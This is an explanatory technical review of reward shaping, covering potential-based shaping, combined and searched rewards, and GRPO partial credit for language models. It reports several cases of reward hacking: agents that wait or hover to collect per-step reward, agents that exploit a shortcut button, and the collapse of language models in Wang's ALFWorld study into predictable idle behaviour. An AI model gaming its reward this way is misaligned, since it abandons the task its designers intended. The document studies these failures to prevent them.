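Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number can make a worse policy become the best. Other shaping rewards can be harmless in a particular task, but only this form is safe in all tasks. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have nevertheless relied on simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee.

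Potential-based shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies as well as the best one, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. It therefore cannot correct an original reward that has the wrong optimum.

### The potential at the end of an episode

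The term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero in an endless episode with γ below 1. If the episode stops, the term remains and depends on the agent's final state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which shaping makes the worse of two endings score higher. The good ending earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the bad one earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, so shaping adds γ times the ending's potential. With γ = 0.9, the good ending is worth 100 + 9 = 109 points and the bad one is worth 900. The bad ending scores higher whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

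The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever situation the episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. The same situation can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward for the last move, but this only shifts the problem to the situations just before the end. Without discounting, any constant works as well as zero if all endings share it, which is why the goal's score of 9 did no harm in Klassen's example.

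A zero potential at the time limit can itself cause problems during learning. Müller and Kudenko trained a simple learner on a grid where each step cost one point, with potentials between −20 and −19. When time ran out, the potential jumped to zero, and the learner received a shaping reward of 19 to 20 points wherever it was. In some runs, the learner kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had stopped. It would in theory have found the goal eventually, but it did not in the time allowed.

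### What evolution sees of it

A search that ranks candidates by their total reward gets no help from potential-based shaping that meets these conditions. Take the robot that starts ten metres from the lamp, with Φ equal to minus its distance, no discounting, and a potential of zero at the end. Controllers A, B and C, which bring the robot 4, 6 and 9 metres closer, would collect these shaping rewards:

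| Controller | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The last step brings the shaping total to 10 points each time. A controller that reaches the lamp also gets 10 points from shaping, plus its milestone reward. Shaping therefore gives rewards throughout a run, but they add up to the same total for every candidate, so candidates still tie if they all fail.

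Several papers make parts of this argument. *EvIL* (2024) observes that the shaping terms cancel for every policy, so they can affect only the speed of learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with a final potential of zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studies learners that usually take the action that looks best and sometimes take a random one. Its measure of exploration efficiency depends only on returns, so shaping does not change it. The paper acknowledges that this may seem surprising given how well shaping works in practice.

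Shaping with a fixed potential can help some reinforcement learners because they react to a reward before the rest of the episode has cancelled it. If a move towards the lamp earns two points, a temporal-difference learner immediately raises its value estimate for that move. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Eric Wiewiora that this shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. It helps by making those initial estimates better, so it can't help an evolutionary search in this way, because the search has no value estimates.

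REINFORCE, which updates the controller only after the episode ends, gains little more from shaping rewards than evolution does. Under controller A, the shaping rewards from each step onwards add up to 10, 9, 8 and 7. These totals equal the robot's distances from the lamp before each move, so they would be the same whichever action the robot took next. Averaged over many episodes, the shaping rewards therefore have no effect on the controller's updates, although subtracting a suitable potential can make the updates less noisy.

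The added constant harms some evolutionary searches. Suppose one candidate out of 150 reaches the lamp and scores 10 points, while the others score zero. An algorithm that picks parents in proportion to fitness, like the one in the Wankelmut experiment, would pick the successful candidate every time. If shaping adds 10 points to every score, that candidate has 20 of the total 1,510 points, and its chance of being picked falls to 1.3%. The constant would not affect an algorithm that uses only the order of the scores.

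Candidates need the same starting positions for a fair comparison, because the constant depends on where they start. A robot that starts 20 metres from the lamp collects 20 shaping points, and one that starts 10 metres away collects 10.

The other is the discount factor. If a designer copies a shaping reward with γ = 0.99 from a reinforcement learner into a search that adds up rewards without discounting, the terms no longer cancel. A robot that stands ten metres from the lamp then earns 0.1 points per step, or about 110 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, including the final jump to zero. A robot that drives to the lamp in four steps and ends the episode collects only about 20, half of them from the milestone, so the search favours standing still. The shaping reward needs γ = 1 to match the search's undiscounted total.

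### Keeping the final potential

A designer can give evolution a signal by leaving the final potential in place. The shaping rewards of the three controllers then add up to 4, 6 and 9, one point for each metre gained. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* recommends keeping the final potential for reinforcement learning too, because it gives the learner a lasting incentive to explore in the right direction. The price is the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. (A language-model experiment described in a later section made the same choice.)

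If rewards are not discounted and two candidates start from the same state, shaping can reverse their order only if their final potentials differ by more than their task rewards do. In the example from Grześ, the potentials differ by 990 points and the rewards by only 100. If each milestone is worth more than the whole range of the potential, a candidate that reaches more milestones always ranks higher, and the potential only orders candidates that have reached the same number.

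The final-position reward in the Wankelmut experiment fits this pattern. Schmickl and colleagues do not present it as potential-based shaping, but the connection follows from their formulas. Define the potential as

Φ = quality of the robot's cell × current goal

where the goal is +1 or −1, as before. The changes in Φ over an episode add up to its final value minus its initial value. The final-position reward is exactly that final value, and the initial value is the same for all candidates that start in the same cell of the same world. Evolution would therefore have ranked candidates identically if the robot had received the change in Φ at every step.

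The cumulative reward uses the same Φ but pays out Φ itself at every step. Nothing cancels, and a robot in a good position collects the same points again and again. For the 20-cell row with thresholds of ±0.9, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Behaviour over 250 steps | Cumulative reward | Final-position reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits below the upper threshold | 209 | 0.84 |
| Shuttles for the whole episode | 19 | −0.43 |
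| Switches once and stays there | −218 | −0.91 |

Waiting scores highest in both columns, so the final-position reward on its own also has the wrong optimum. But waiting now beats shuttling by only 1.27 points, compared with 190 under the cumulative reward, and a reward of about 0.06 points per switch would cancel that advantage. The robot that switches once and stays at the top would need a switch reward of 1.76 points to beat the waiting robot, compared with about 428 under the cumulative reward. The final-position figures do not grow with the length of the episode, because Φ always lies between −1 and +1.

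In the experiment, the switch reward was so large that position could affect the ranking only among candidates with equal numbers of switches. Setting the final potential to zero would have removed that effect too, leaving only the switch reward to rank candidates.

### The same best behaviour, learned at different speeds

A reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged and still make it almost impossible to learn. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in the task where the controller has to find and remember an invisible path. They subtracted 1/128 of a point for every step off the path, in episodes of up to 128 steps. A controller that has learned the path never steps off it, so the penalty did not change the best behaviour. Yet the success rate fell to zero for all six network designs. The controllers learned to stay on squares they had already found to be safe until time ran out.

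Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for properties that make some rewards faster to learn from than others. They generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only 5,000 made the intended route the best behaviour, and even with those, the speed of Q-learning, a simple temporal-difference method, varied widely.

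They identified two useful properties. One is a large action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, which makes the right action easier to recognise. The other is that the learner doesn't need to look far ahead. They measured this by lowering the discount factor until the intended behaviour was no longer the best one. Learning was usually faster with rewards that kept the intended behaviour best even at a low discount factor.

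In a row of 60 squares with a goal at the far end, the action gap was about 0.0024 when the only reward was one point for reaching the goal. With a penalty of one point per step instead, the gap was about 0.0485, twenty times as large, and Q-learning learned faster. The penalty makes actions look worse once the learner has tried them, so the learner explores untried actions more systematically. Evolution would not benefit in the same way, because all candidates that fail to reach the goal in the time allowed lose the same number of points.

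Sowerby and colleagues then added 19 subgoals, one every three squares. The agent lost one point for an ordinary step and only 0.7 for a step onto a subgoal. It learned more slowly with this reward than with one that had the same step penalty and a reward at the goal but no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal than when they were constant. When every square had a reward, one carefully calculated set worked well, but another set with an action gap near zero did much worse. The best behaviour was the same under all of these rewards. The experiments show that frequent rewards can slow learning, but they used small tasks and mainly one algorithm, so they do not establish a general recipe.

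### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the best return still available from each situation as the potential. If the estimate is perfect, the best action in every situation has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a value below zero, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. In one of their tests, described by Klassen, an agent had to cross a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent lost one point per step. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. The starting corner of a 10 × 10 grid is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −18/0.8 = −22.5.

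Milestones can also define a potential. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps t that a direct trip to the goal would take, and used

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals already reached. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The agent gets an early reward for each flag but cannot profit from repeating its progress.

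Even a perfect potential may fail if it does not match the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning the exact values for a 25 × 25 grid as its potential. When all its estimates started at zero, it learned quickly. When they started at +1, every action it tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it had to try them all. When they started at −1, almost any action looked like an improvement, and the learner could settle on a poor one. Neither of these versions learned the task within 100,000 steps.

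Adding a constant to the potential can correct such a mismatch without changing which situations the potential favours. With γ = 0.95, lowering every potential by 20 raises the reward for each ordinary step by one point, since 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. Müller and Kudenko also tried such shifts with a neural network on Mountain Car, using the car's speed as the potential. In this task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses a point per step. The network solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts, and did better with the one that cancelled the step penalty.

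Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small step in the right direction. With γ = 0.99, an agent that improves its potential from 100 to 101 receives 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, even though the guarantee for the whole episode still holds.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, avoid designing a potential by hand. They use the learner's current value estimate V, multiplied by a constant:

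Φ = η × V

The potential changes as the estimate improves. Using this method requires changing only one line of an existing program. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). On a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the upper limit was about 0.11. The best η was roughly three times that limit and reduced the number of updates by about 20%.

They also tested the method on 40 Atari games with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. With the best non-zero η for each game, 21 games improved by more than 10%, five of them by more than 100%, and six got worse. These counts are somewhat better than a single setting chosen in advance would give, because the best of six settings was picked after the results were known.

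The proof does not cover the Atari results, because with γ = 0.99 the upper limit for η is about 0.005, but the games used values from 0.5 to 10. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that for the simplest temporal-difference method, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. At η = 2, which worked best overall, this would triple the learning rate. DQN's updates differ from that simple case, but all the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate, so part of the improvement may come from larger updates.

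Bootstrapped reward shaping, which is named for improving one estimate with the help of another, does not solve the bootstrap problem. If a milestone is the only reward and the learner has never reached it, the value estimates contain no information about where the milestone is, and neither does a potential made from them.

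## How have per-step and milestone rewards been combined?

Most designers who combine per-step and milestone rewards do so without potential functions, so they lose the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. They add the rewards with fixed weights, fade out the per-step reward during training, reward subtasks, or use a search to find the per-step reward.

### Adding the rewards with fixed weights

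The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

R = α × (milestone rewards) + β × (sum of the per-step rewards)

The weights α and β stay the same throughout training. If αM is greater than βD, the per-step reward only breaks ties, as in the Wankelmut combinations. M is the number of points given for each milestone before weighting, and D is the largest possible difference between the per-step totals of two episodes.

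If the lamp robot earns 10 points for touching the lamp and 0.01 points per metre, controllers A, B and C score 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09. An algorithm that ranks candidates still picks C. Until a candidate touches the lamp, an evolution strategy that uses the raw scores would take steps only a hundredth as large as it would with one point per metre. Some methods for training language models rescale the rewards before each update, which can cancel the chosen weights (the next section explains how).

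Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, used a weighted sum to train robot arms. They first trained a model to watch a robot's camera images and score its progress on a task from 0 to 1. Its training data included about 27,000 successful and failed episodes. In many of the failures, which they produced deliberately in simulation, the robot hit something, missed its grasp or dropped the object, and the correct score fell after the mistake. The robot moves in chunks of five time steps. After each chunk, its reward is

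r = 1 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0) + (5 / T) × progress score

where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If T is 500, each score has a weight of 0.01 and the robot receives at most 100 of them. The scores can therefore add up to no more than 1, the reward for completing the task. Without discounting, a robot that fails cannot earn more than one that succeeds.

If completing the task ends the episode, this sum can still favour a slow success over a fast one. A robot that finishes after 25 chunks, with an average score of 0.5, earns about 1.13 points. A robot that makes the same progress but then holds the object just above its target, at a score of 0.9, and lets go only in the last chunk earns about 1.8. Discounting by 1% per chunk would roughly remove this incentive, because each chunk of delay would then lose the robot 0.01 points and gain it 0.009.

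For training on a real robot, Fang and colleagues instead gave each chunk the progress score minus 1, except for the chunk that completed the task, which earned the score without the deduction. Delay therefore lowers the total reward unless the progress score is 1. Adding the progress score raised the success rate from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each rate comes from ten trials, so the combined gain is five more successes in 20 attempts. In simulation, with 500 trials at each checkpoint, they describe the results only as "competitive or improved" compared with the milestone reward alone.

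A learned per-step reward also adds its errors to the total reward. The reward model's scores were off by 0.08 on average across the test set, but by 0.26 on recordings from real robots. A controller that finds a situation the model scores too highly can collect the extra reward at every step.

### Fading the per-step reward out

A designer who wants early guidance but not a lasting incentive can reduce the per-step weight during training. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, did this with simulated ants, bugs and spiders that fought each other while training adjusted both their bodies and their tactics. The reward was

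R = κR_d + (1 − κ)R_s

where R_d is the per-step reward and R_s the reward for the result of the fight. The factor κ starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to 0:

κ = max((T − t) / T, 0)

Here t is the current round of training and T is the round in which the per-step reward disappears. In one of the games, each animal had to get past its opponent and reach a line behind it. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. With T = 1,000, a win was worth 250 points in round 250, when the per-step reward still had three quarters of its original weight.

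Huang and colleagues added the per-step reward because wins alone gave too little feedback for learning. They also began with about 100 rounds of training in basic movement, because without it the spider could learn to avoid the fight by jumping over its opponent. In a second game, sumo wrestling, both animals lost 1,000 points for a draw, because otherwise they might not have learned to attack.

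The length of the fade determines how much of the training rewards only the final result. In both the race to the line and sumo, the per-step reward faded to zero over 1,000 rounds. Training for the race lasted 1,000 rounds, so the per-step reward disappeared only at the end. Sumo training lasted 2,000 rounds, so the agents were rewarded only for the result in the second half.

Fading must also leave the search enough time to unlearn a wrong optimum. If the Wankelmut rewards faded in this way, with one point per switch, the earlier weight calculation implies that waiting would score higher than shuttling until κ fell below about 0.1. For the first 90% of the fade, the search would select robots that wait. With a larger milestone reward, shuttling would start to score higher earlier in the fade.

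A fade can also come too early, because the formula depends on the round number and not on how well the controllers perform. If none of them has reached the milestone by round T, every candidate scores zero from then on, and the bootstrap problem returns. This is less of a danger in a fight between two animals, because one of them usually wins. Huang and colleagues mainly compared animals with evolving bodies to animals with fixed bodies, and that comparison does not show how much the fading helped.

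### Paying for subtasks

Instead of rewarding every step, a designer can split a long task into parts and reward each one:

R = b × (number of subtasks completed) + S × (1 if the whole task is complete, otherwise 0)

Rewarding a robot for each subtask it completes gives it an early reward for partial success and no reward for waiting between subtasks. Each subtask must count only once per episode, or the robot could get more reward by repeatedly putting a cup down and picking it up again.

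In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared subtask rewards with finer progress rewards on ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm. A small network used observations of the arm to estimate its progress on the current subtask and determine when the subtask was complete. The researchers trained with PPO and with their own variant of it, SAPO (semantic-aware policy optimization).

SAPO changes how a failure affects earlier actions. If the arm completes three subtasks and fails at the fourth, it gets no final reward. PPO passes this shortfall back through the whole episode, which makes the correct actions in the first three subtasks look worse than they were. SAPO weakens the shortfall whenever it passes from a failed subtask back into the one before. The success rates were:

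| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Success + subtasks | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Success + progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Success + fading progress | not tested | 89.6% |

Subtask rewards worked better than progress rewards under SAPO but worse under PPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that progress rewards help a weak controller explore, but can later dilute the signal for finishing the task and steer training towards local gains. The final version of their method therefore gradually fades out the progress reward during training.

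The differences are too small to support this explanation by themselves. Under SAPO, subtask and progress rewards differed by two successes in 500 trials (50 on each of ten tasks), and fading the progress reward added three. Chance could shift each success rate by about three percentage points, or 15 trials. Switching from PPO to SAPO while rewarding only success added 48 successes, far more than any change of reward did.

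Subtask rewards also depend on someone dividing the task sensibly and on a reliable test of whether each subtask is complete. About 96% of the completions reported by Zhang and colleagues' network were real, but the network missed about 11% of real completions. If such misses were independent, it would detect all five subtasks of a successful five-part task only 56% of the time.

### Searching for the per-step reward

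The remaining approach hands the design of the per-step reward to a search with two loops. The inner loop trains a controller with a candidate reward r. The outer loop tests the trained controller on the real goal and uses the result to choose the next candidates:

inner loop: π_r = the controller that training finds when it maximises r

outer loop: r* = the reward r for which J(π_r) is highest

J measures task success, such as the share of episodes in which the controller reaches the milestone. The inner loop never receives J as a reward. A per-step reward that taught the Wankelmut robot to wait would produce a controller that never switches, so the outer loop would discard that reward.

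*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) evolved reward functions as small computer programs. A shorter paper on the same project, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), describes a test on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could not eat while it was thirsty. Drinking removed its thirst for one step, after which it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The outer loop counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry, which was in effect a count of meals because each meal removed its hunger for one step.

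Agents that learned from the evolved rewards ate more than agents rewarded only for not being hungry. A reward that also depends on thirst can draw an agent to the water before it has eaten anything. The evolved rewards also beat the best reward found in an earlier exhaustive search of a small set. When Niekum added random numbers as useless inputs, evolution still produced rewards that ignored them, and it slowed down only a little.

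Niekum contrasts evolved rewards with potential-based shaping, which leaves the problem unchanged and which an agent can learn to ignore. Evolved rewards deliberately define a new problem that is easier to learn and has a similar solution. Only the test in the outer loop checks whether the solution is similar enough.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to simulated walking. Their method, AutoRL, searched for better weights for the parts of the standard reward, such as speed, survival and effort. The outer loop measured only the distance travelled or, in a standing-up task, the height reached. They call the search evolutionary, but it used a statistical model to predict from the finished runs which untried weights were promising, rather than breeding new weights from parents.

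On Humanoid with SAC, AutoRL scored 489% higher than a search of the same size that tuned the learning settings and kept the standard reward. The gains on simpler robots were smaller, and with PPO, AutoRL beat that search on only two of four tasks. A simple outer goal did not always produce the behavior a person would want. When the goal was to get as high as possible, the humanoid rose steadily, but only to just above a kneeling position.

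The outer loop can also have a bootstrap problem, because J is zero for every candidate reward if none of them produces a controller that ever succeeds. In earlier work on robot navigation, the outer loop could use reaching the goal as its measure because many of the goals were nearby and easy to reach, as Faust and colleagues explain.

In the newest systems, a language model writes the candidate rewards as program code. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, gave a model three different sets of instructions: to invent unusual rewards, to make cautious improvements to the best one so far, or to combine and alter two good ones. Early rounds relied mainly on invention and later ones on the other two. The system kept the five best rewards from all rounds as examples for the model. These are its results on four robot tasks, each in the task's own units:

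| Task | Reward for success only | Hand-written reward | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 7.26 |
| AllegroHand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 23.45 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 8.96 |

The hand-written rewards came with the benchmark and did not go through a comparable search. Three other automated methods with the same budget also beat them on average, so trying many rewards probably accounts for much of the advantage.

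On one two-handed lifting task, none of the rewards in the first round led to any success. According to Chang and colleagues, the language model examined the failed rewards and wrote one that worked. Random changes to a list of weights could not use failures this way.

### What a search costs, and how it can mislead

The outer loop takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward needs a full training run. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, so a search took ten times as long as ordinary training and needed 100 times as many machines. Chang and colleagues tried 16 rewards in each of five rounds, or 80 training runs per task. On a pen-handling task, the success rate rose from 39% after 16 runs to 65% after 48 and 90% after 80. Another 32 runs raised it to only 92%. Chang and colleagues then trained five more controllers with the winning reward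 to check the result.

A designer can save money by training each candidate only once, but then the search may select a lucky run. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let evolution decide how the weights of three per-step rewards should change during training. The full reward was

r = r_task + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × closeness]

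The agency reward paid for any action that changed the agent's position, direction or load. The novelty reward paid less each time the agent returned to the same situation, and the closeness reward paid more near the goal. Five points defined each weight's curve over time, so evolution had 15 numbers to choose. With 12 candidates and 15 generations, a search needed up to 180 training runs, all with the same random seed. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten controllers with each winning schedule, using ten seeds, and compared their average task rewards. The tasks were two grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key and open a locked door:

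| How the weights were chosen | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Differential evolution | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |

All four evolutionary algorithms beat the task reward on the first task, though by less than the typical variation between seeds. On the second task, two of them selected schedules that had scored well on the one seed used in the search but scored zero with seven of the ten seeds. The best score on that task appeared in the first generation, before any selection.

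Three fixed, equal weights scored zero on both tasks, and so did a hand-made schedule that moved from agency to novelty to closeness. The reversed schedule scored zero on the first task and 0.628 on the second. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes that the timing of the rewards matters, and the reversed schedule gives some support for this. But evolution could also change the overall size of the weights, and the two algorithms that did better on the second task ended up with smaller ones. The hand-made rewards may have failed partly because they were too large. An agent that only turns on the spot collects the agency reward at every step.

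In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) measured how much a search can overstate its results. His candidates rewarded four events in similar grid worlds: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. He compared CMA-ES with random guessing, giving each method 120 candidates and training every candidate three times on each of two tasks. Including a retest of the three best candidates from each method, the comparison took 1,560 training runs.

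The top three rewards from CMA-ES fell from 0.68–0.71 in the search to 0.50–0.60 in the retest, while the top three from random guessing rose to 0.62–0.63. In the final evaluation, the two winning rewards showed no clear difference on the tasks used for the search. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as making the rewards for pickups and doors positive and not giving them repeatedly. With 120 guesses, several would get these right by chance. The winning CMA-ES reward counted only the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door in each episode, the same rule that prevents a robot from gaining extra reward by repeating a subtask.

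The searched reward helped on a new task, scoring 0.457 compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone. But a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and the locked door scored 0.768.

Metoyer then added a button that satisfied all the agent's built-in needs at once and gave it the reward for doing so. On one of the original tasks, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents that had only the task reward. The agents got almost all their built-in reward by pressing the button, so that reward no longer led them to the key and the door. The outer loop had not rejected this reward because the button did not exist during the search. Metoyer recommends that the search include any shortcuts a designer can foresee.

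### Four rewards for one travel planner

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of a summed reward, a partly graded reward, a milestone reward and a staged reward for training language models on the same task. The task is TravelPlanner, in which a model searches for flights, restaurants and rooms and then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it meets both the common-sense rules, such as visiting cities in a reasonable order and not repeating restaurants, and the user's hard constraints, such as a budget or a ban on flights.

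For each group, one score gives the share of requirements that the plan meets, and a second score is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues built four rewards from these scores:

- SUM adds all the scores, including one for complete success.
- MACRO adds only the all-or-nothing scores for the two groups and for complete success.
- SUCCESS pays one point if the plan meets every requirement.
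- CURRICULUM starts with SUM and changes to SUCCESS during training.

A plan that meets every hard constraint but breaks one of eight common-sense rules earns 0.875 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 points under SUM, one point under MACRO and none under SUCCESS. Wu and colleagues call SUM a dense reward, but all four rewards come at the end of the episode and differ only in how finely they grade attempts.

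They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before any training, the models succeeded on at most 0.1% of the test queries, so the SUCCESS reward would hardly ever have been paid. Each model first learned to imitate 1,198 successful plans by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, using 1,000 queries and groups of eight attempts at each. The success rates on 1,000 test queries were:

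| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| SUM | 33.1% | 47.0% | **62.8%** |
| MACRO | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| SUCCESS | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| CURRICULUM | **34.9%** | **49.9%** | 57.0% |

The staged reward did best with the two smaller models and worst with the largest, where SUM did best. Wu and colleagues explain that small models need guidance in stages, while the largest can use the detailed reward directly and gains nothing from changing the reward halfway through.

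The starting success rates fit part of this explanation. With SUCCESS, GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Such groups would make up at least 56% of the total at a success rate of 6.9%, and at least 17% at 19.7%. By this reasoning, SUCCESS should have done especially badly with the smallest model, but it came second there, 1.1 points behind the staged reward.

With 1,000 queries, chance can move a success rate by about three percentage points in either direction, and many of the gaps are smaller than that. The winner led the runner-up by 1.1, 1.7 and 1.9 points at the three model sizes. The staged reward's 5.8-point deficit with the largest model is harder to explain by the choice of test queries, although another training run might also have given a different result. Wu and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome is not enough, because SUCCESS never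 came first. But SUCCESS was never more than 3.3 points behind the winner, and training with it more than tripled every model's success rate.

The learning algorithm made a larger difference for the smallest model. With the MACRO reward, GRPO reached 30.1%, while two variants designed to explore more reached 36.9% and 37.5%. With the largest model and the SUM reward, plain GRPO beat both variants by more than four points.

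Wu and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered with the help of a search engine for Wikipedia. The average accuracy ranked the rewards differently:

| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| SUM | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| MACRO | **25.6%** | 34.2% | **42.9%** |
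| SUCCESS | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| CURRICULUM | 16.9% | **35.0%** | 41.1% |

With the smallest model, the staged reward did best on travel planning but worst of the four rewards here. With the largest model, SUM fell from first place to last and left the model 5.2 points less accurate than before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to a reward that was too detailed and specific to travel planning. SUCCESS also reduced the largest model's accuracy, by 3.2 points, so the detail of the reward cannot be the only cause.

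## What goes wrong when language models are trained with partial credit?

Wu and colleagues trained their travel planners with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. This comparison can cancel the weight that a designer gives to partial credit. When all attempts at a task fail, partial credit worth a hundredth of a success can influence training as strongly as a success would. The result of training then depends on what the partial credit measures.

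### How the weight cancels

For each task, GRPO collects a group of attempts and converts each attempt's reward R into an advantage A:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their average, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

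When only success is rewarded, every advantage is zero in a group where all attempts fail. Such groups are common on hard tasks. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups of eight.

Partial credit breaks the tie. Let sᵢ be the partial-credit score of attempt i, and λ the weight the designer gives it. In an all-fail group, every attempt has the same task reward C, so

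Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ

Subtracting the group average removes C and leaves λ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. The standard deviation of the rewards is λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Without the tiny ε, the advantage is

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

The weight has disappeared. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, derives this result and tests its consequences.

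Suppose four attempts have partial-credit scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives their advantages when all four fail, and when the first attempt succeeds and earns one extra point:

| Group | Weight λ | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 1 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| All fail | 0.01 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Attempt 1 succeeds | 1 | +1.52 | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 |
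| Attempt 1 succeeds | 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

The weight λ works as intended when one of the four attempts succeeds. With λ = 0.01, the three failures then get nearly the same advantage. But when all four fail, the weight has almost no effect, and the fourth attempt gets an advantage nearly as large as a successful attempt would. With ε at its usual value of one millionth, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 to halve the advantages.

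The cancellation depends on partial credit causing most of the differences between rewards. If the attempts also differ in another small reward, such as a penalty for invalid actions, then at a low enough λ that reward causes most of the differences instead.

### A reward for predicting the next observation

Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An episode lasted up to 50 steps, and success earned 10 points. At each step, the model also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location. A program gave the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1, and the model received

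0.1 × (Φ at this step − Φ at the previous step)

These changes total at most 0.1 points over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but Φ depends on the model's predictions as well as its situation, so the guarantee from Ng and colleagues does not apply.

All three models ended with a success rate at or near zero. The 4-billion-parameter model improved to 34% at training step 25, began to decline around step 45, and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the models predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps in each episode, and solved no tasks. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy one. Wang named the paper after an old puzzle in the theory of mind: why an agent built to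 minimise surprise would not simply stay in a dark room.

The collapse reinforces itself. As the model moves towards predictable situations, it succeeds less often, so more groups fail completely and the prediction reward has more influence on training. The share of all-fail groups rose to 100% in the two runs where Wang tracked it.

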